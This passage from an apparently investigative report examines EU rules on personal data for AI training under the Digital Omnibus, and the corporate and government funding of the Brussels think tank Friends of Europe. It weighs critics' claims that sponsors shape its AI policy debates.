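- Pseudonymisation replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes, though someone with the right additional information can still identify the person.
- Federated learning trains a model across several hospitals without moving their records. The hospitals share only updates to the model, which can themselves reveal some information.
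- Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model.

These methods work best on organised records, such as those in a hospital, and are less suited to text from the internet, where information about one person may appear on many pages. The noise that differential privacy adds also tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, which conflicts with the aim of serving diverse populations. The EU's Data Union Strategy favours pseudonymisation and includes plans for data labs that would offer it as a trusted service, according to a Council of the EU document.

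Data protection authorities objected mainly to another part of the package, the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have taken some pseudonymised data outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council also rejected it. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed its removal from an early Council draft.

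ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes Article 88c, the rule on legitimate interest, as rejected during the negotiations, but the Council included it in its final position as Article 88bis. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb called the result "digital expropriation". It argued that companies could use almost any personal data for AI without consent, including data from people who had never been their customers, and that the largest American companies would benefit most because they already hold the most data.

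The disagreement is partly about what the new article would change. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, although the legality of doing so is disputed, and that the article would write the practice into law. On a narrow reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case. noyb expects the article to tilt that assessment in the companies' favour from the start.

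People would keep the right to object under either reading, but it offers limited protection because, as ztfr.eu points out, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model after training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) is among the supporters of the Commission's approach, and its contributors had recommended adopting both Article 88c and the exception for special category data.

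The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and added safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The journalist Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, although noyb wrote that Germany had supported the text. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and in early October its political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate the final text only after Parliament has settled its position.

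## Who pays for the debates, and what critics say

Google, one of Friends of Europe's largest funders, had a speaker at the dinner on digital government and commissioned the studies behind the economic figures in the dinner report. Friends of Europe names its partners, which pay towards projects, and gives a range for each one's contribution. It also names its members, which pay a fee, but does not publish the amounts.

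### What the lists show

Friends of Europe's *List of organisations that contributed to the revenues* for 2024 places only the European Commission and Google in the top band of €250,000 to €500,000. The next band, €40,000 to €250,000, included Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Vodafone, Mastercard, and the Chinese and US missions to the EU. Workday and the International Center for Future Generations, which both had speakers at that year's AI & Society Forum, paid up to €40,000 each.

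In the 2025 edition, Friends of Europe listed the Commission as the only funder in its top band. Google was in the next band down, €101,000 to €250,000, with TCS, China's mission, Coca-Cola and the Africa-Europe Foundation. Philips and Netflix paid €51,000 to €100,000, and Vodafone and HealthAI paid €10,000 to €50,000.

Google almost certainly paid less in 2025 than in 2024, but the difference could be a few euros or nearly €400,000. It is unclear whether TCS and China's mission paid more or less, because the 2024 band was so wide. Adding up the lowest and highest possible amounts for all 34 partners gives a 2025 total of between €1.3 million and €3.3 million. Google's share was therefore between 3% and 17%.

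The partner lists leave out exact sums, membership fees and the project each payment supported, so Google's 2024 contribution may or may not have paid for work on AI. Several companies, including TCS, Vodafone and Philips, are both partners and members, so they pay membership fees on top of their partner contributions.

Friends of Europe's *List of members (2025) revenues from membership fees* names about 120 organisations and individuals. The technology companies include Microsoft, its subsidiary LinkedIn, IBM Belgium, Workday, TCS and Vodafone. GSMA Europe, which represents mobile operators, is also a member. Google is not. The main AI policy group on the list is the Centre for Future Generations, formerly the International Center for Future Generations. Most of the other members, such as drug companies, foreign governments' missions, UN agencies and charities, have little to do with technology.

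The list also includes the consultancies Afore Consulting, FTI Consulting and Fleishman-Hillard, which have lobbied for large technology companies. Friends of Europe does not list their clients, so a company could follow the debates through a consultancy without appearing on either list.

Membership also brings access to closed events such as the off-the-record call with Dragoș Tudorache.

### Partners and speakers at the AI events

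The table covers the AI and digital events for which some information is available about partners or about speakers from paying organisations. Some event pages identify a co-organiser only by its logo, with no details of its contribution.

| Event | Named partner or supporter | Speakers from paying organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI & Society Forum, September 2024 | Not identified | Workday; International Center for Future Generations |
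| Dinner on AI in government, May 2025 | Not identified | Google |
| TEPS European Policy Summit, November 2025 | TCS | No TCS speaker in the published summary |
| Dinner on AI in healthcare, late 2025 | Roche and Philips | Roche; HealthAI, a co-host |
| Debate on special category data, probably 2026 | Not identified | Philips, a partner in 2025 |
| Roundtable on the geopolitics of AI, October 2026 | School of Moral Ambition | Not stated |

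The healthcare dinner exposes a gap in the disclosures, because Roche is on neither the partner list nor the member list for 2025. Friends of Europe says it names the "ultimate funder" even when money arrives through an intermediary, so a Roche payment passed on by HealthAI should have appeared under Roche's name. The omission could be innocent, since Roche may have paid in another year, paid a co-host for costs that never went through Friends of Europe's accounts, or helped in kind. But in each case, readers of the lists would not learn that Roche had supported a debate about rules for its own products.

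### What campaigners said in 2021

Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne are campaign groups that investigate corporate lobbying. Their report *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) lists Friends of Europe among 14 think tanks and other policy groups "with close ties to Big Tech". Friends of Europe appears only in a table of groups linked to the ten technology companies that spend most on EU lobbying, and is not among the four groups with the most links to those companies. The report makes no separate allegation against it.

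Critics of the think tanks as a group allege that technology companies fund them so that apparently independent bodies will repeat the companies' arguments. According to Bank and colleagues, these think tanks publish studies, respond to consultations and "host debates skewed towards their funders' interests".

The detailed examples all concern organisations other than Friends of Europe. In May 2021 the European Policy Centre held a discussion of the Digital Markets Act in partnership with Apple, and the speakers included two associations that Apple helps to fund. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, and the organisers turned Corporate Europe Observatory away because it was not a member. Before the Commission had published its new platform rules, another think tank, the European Centre for International Political Economy, published a Google-sponsored study that estimated their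 cost at about €85 billion. In a leaked strategy paper, Google described think tank publications on those rules as key moments in its lobbying.

Bank and colleagues also give examples that weaken the general charge. The economic think tank Bruegel, one of the four groups with the most links, called for stricter control of mergers. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, which had ties to eight of the ten companies, published a study of the Digital Markets Act that Bank and colleagues considered rather balanced. They argue that funding can still subtly affect a think tank's coverage over the medium term, but they don't measure such an effect.

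They give the 14 groups a combined declared lobbying budget of €2.29 million. That total cannot include the €3.75–4 million that Friends of Europe alone declared for 2020, according to LobbyFacts' *Friends of Europe (FoE)*, a profile based on the EU's lobby register. LobbyFacts warns that Friends of Europe's figure may be too high. The think tank also declared the equivalent of 27.5 full-time lobbyists, so it probably counted most of its staff and spending as lobbying. In 2021, the register stopped requiring think tanks to declare their lobbying spending.

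In their 2021 report, Bank and colleagues advised officials not to take part in debates that are closed to the public, held under the Chatham House Rule or held without naming their sponsors. This is the part of the report that applies most directly to Friends of Europe. An official who followed the advice would have declined both the dinner on AI in government and the one on healthcare. In *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a later leaflet for members of the European Parliament, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory give milder advice, asking members to be aware that technology companies may have influenced think tank events and reports.

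In a closed debate, an official may admit doubts about a law that they could not express on a livestream, and a company may describe its compliance problems more honestly. But only the guests can judge whether the discussion favoured a sponsor, so closed debates are easier to justify when the organiser at least names the sponsor and publishes a summary.

### American, European and Chinese money

The investigative outlet Follow the Money later reported in a podcast episode, *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking*, that the most influential think tanks in Brussels receive a third of their funding from American sources. The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for more open lobbying, reports that this was at least €115 million out of roughly €350 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta gave more than €7 million in 2023. Neither account names Friends of Europe, so the figures are not evidence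 about its income.

They also overstate the American share of funding for institutes like Friends of Europe. Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's planning commission, points out that much of the €115 million belongs to American think tanks such as Carnegie and the German Marshall Fund. Blum examined 21 institutes that work mainly on European policy, including Friends of Europe, and estimated that American funders gave them at least €4 million in 2024. Google appeared to be the largest private donor, at around €1 million. It gave Friends of Europe at least €250,000, about a quarter of that €1 million, though both numbers are minimums.

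Nine of the 34 partners that Friends of Europe lists for 2025 are American, including Google, Coca-Cola, Mastercard and the US mission to the EU. The list gives payments only in bands, so these nine provided between 17% and 57% of the money from partners. Using the middle of each band gives a rough estimate of about a third.

An older criticism concerns EU funding. In a European Business Review article, Pieter Cleppe of Open Europe, a British Eurosceptic think tank, called institutes that receive EU grants "cheerleaders for the EU" and said they would question the EU more without the money. He listed Friends of Europe among the recipients that openly favour European integration. On AI, this conflict of interest is at least as direct as Google's, because the Commission proposed both the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus and was Friends of Europe's largest partner in 2025.

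Chinese funding has attracted less attention. Blum writes that China's mission gives some institutes tens of thousands of euros. Friends of Europe received more than €100,000 from the mission in 2025.

### How Friends of Europe answers

Friends of Europe defends itself mainly by citing its openness about funding. It calls its partner list "an effort of full transparency", and most of the names and rough amounts in this section come from its own publications. It discloses more than the think tanks that reveal nothing, but less than Bruegel, which publishes the amount each donor gives. It also cites the guarantee of editorial independence in its contracts.

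Blum ranked Friends of Europe fourth of 20 institutes for funding diversity, with 26 funders of five types. The score counts funders and types but ignores the size of each contribution, so a think tank could score well while relying heavily on one donor. Blum also considers money not tied to a project better for independence. Friends of Europe's membership fees may qualify, but its partner payments are for projects.

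Critics of technology companies do speak at Friends of Europe's events. Yolanda Díaz argued for democratic control of technology at the summit TCS co-organised, and the call for "more stringent regulation" of AI at work came from the forum where Workday spoke. The organisation's *Board of Trustees* page lists Alberto Alemanno, the founder of The Good Lobby, who campaigns for transparency about think tank funding.

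None of this is a direct reply to the 2021 report. Bank and colleagues describe questions that the European Policy Centre and several other bodies did not answer, but they describe no exchange with Friends of Europe. The naming policy addresses the complaint about hidden money, but not the question of whether disclosed funding affects the choice of subjects, speakers and evidence.

### From funding to influence

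At four of the six events in the table, at least one speaker worked for an organisation that had paid Friends of Europe or supported the event. This overlap does not show that the payment secured the invitation. Workday, for example, would be a reasonable guest at a debate on AI and work even if it had paid nothing.

Other cases don't fit a simple exchange of money for a place on the panel. Owkin had a speaker at the debate on special category data but is on neither list for 2025. China's mission was a partner that year, yet nobody represented China on the summit's panel about AI rules around the world. Six events are too few to show whether paying organisations receive more invitations than similar ones that don't.

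The dinner report on AI in government gives the best reason to suspect that funding affected content. It relied on Google-commissioned estimates for its economic case and supported a definition of digital sovereignty that Google could meet. The published report does not show whether Friends of Europe chose those estimates because Google was a funder, because Google's speaker and consultant presented them at the dinner, or because few others were available.

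Funding could also influence the programme without anyone giving instructions. Blum finds no strict causal link between funding and research, but argues that money can have a "framing effect" because think tanks do more work on subjects that have grants available. At Friends of Europe, this would mean that medical technology companies pay for a dinner on medical AI, while a debate on the AI Act's bans might never happen because nobody offered to fund it. The effect need not favour companies, since the School of Moral Ambition was the partner for the roundtable that referred most directly to AI safety.

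This would help explain why the debates rarely covered the bans or the duties for general-purpose models. But staff interests and the Brussels news agenda could also explain the gaps, and Friends of Europe does not publish the proposals it failed to fund.

Internal documents could settle much of this. A partnership contract would show whether a company had bought a speaking slot, a say over the topic or the right to read a report before publication. Successive agenda drafts would show who added or removed a question, and the full invitation list would show whether critics had declined or had never been invited. For the dinner on AI in government, the most useful document would be a draft of the report with any comments from Google. If it showed that Friends of Europe had refused changes Google asked for, it would be better evidence of independence than a contract clause.
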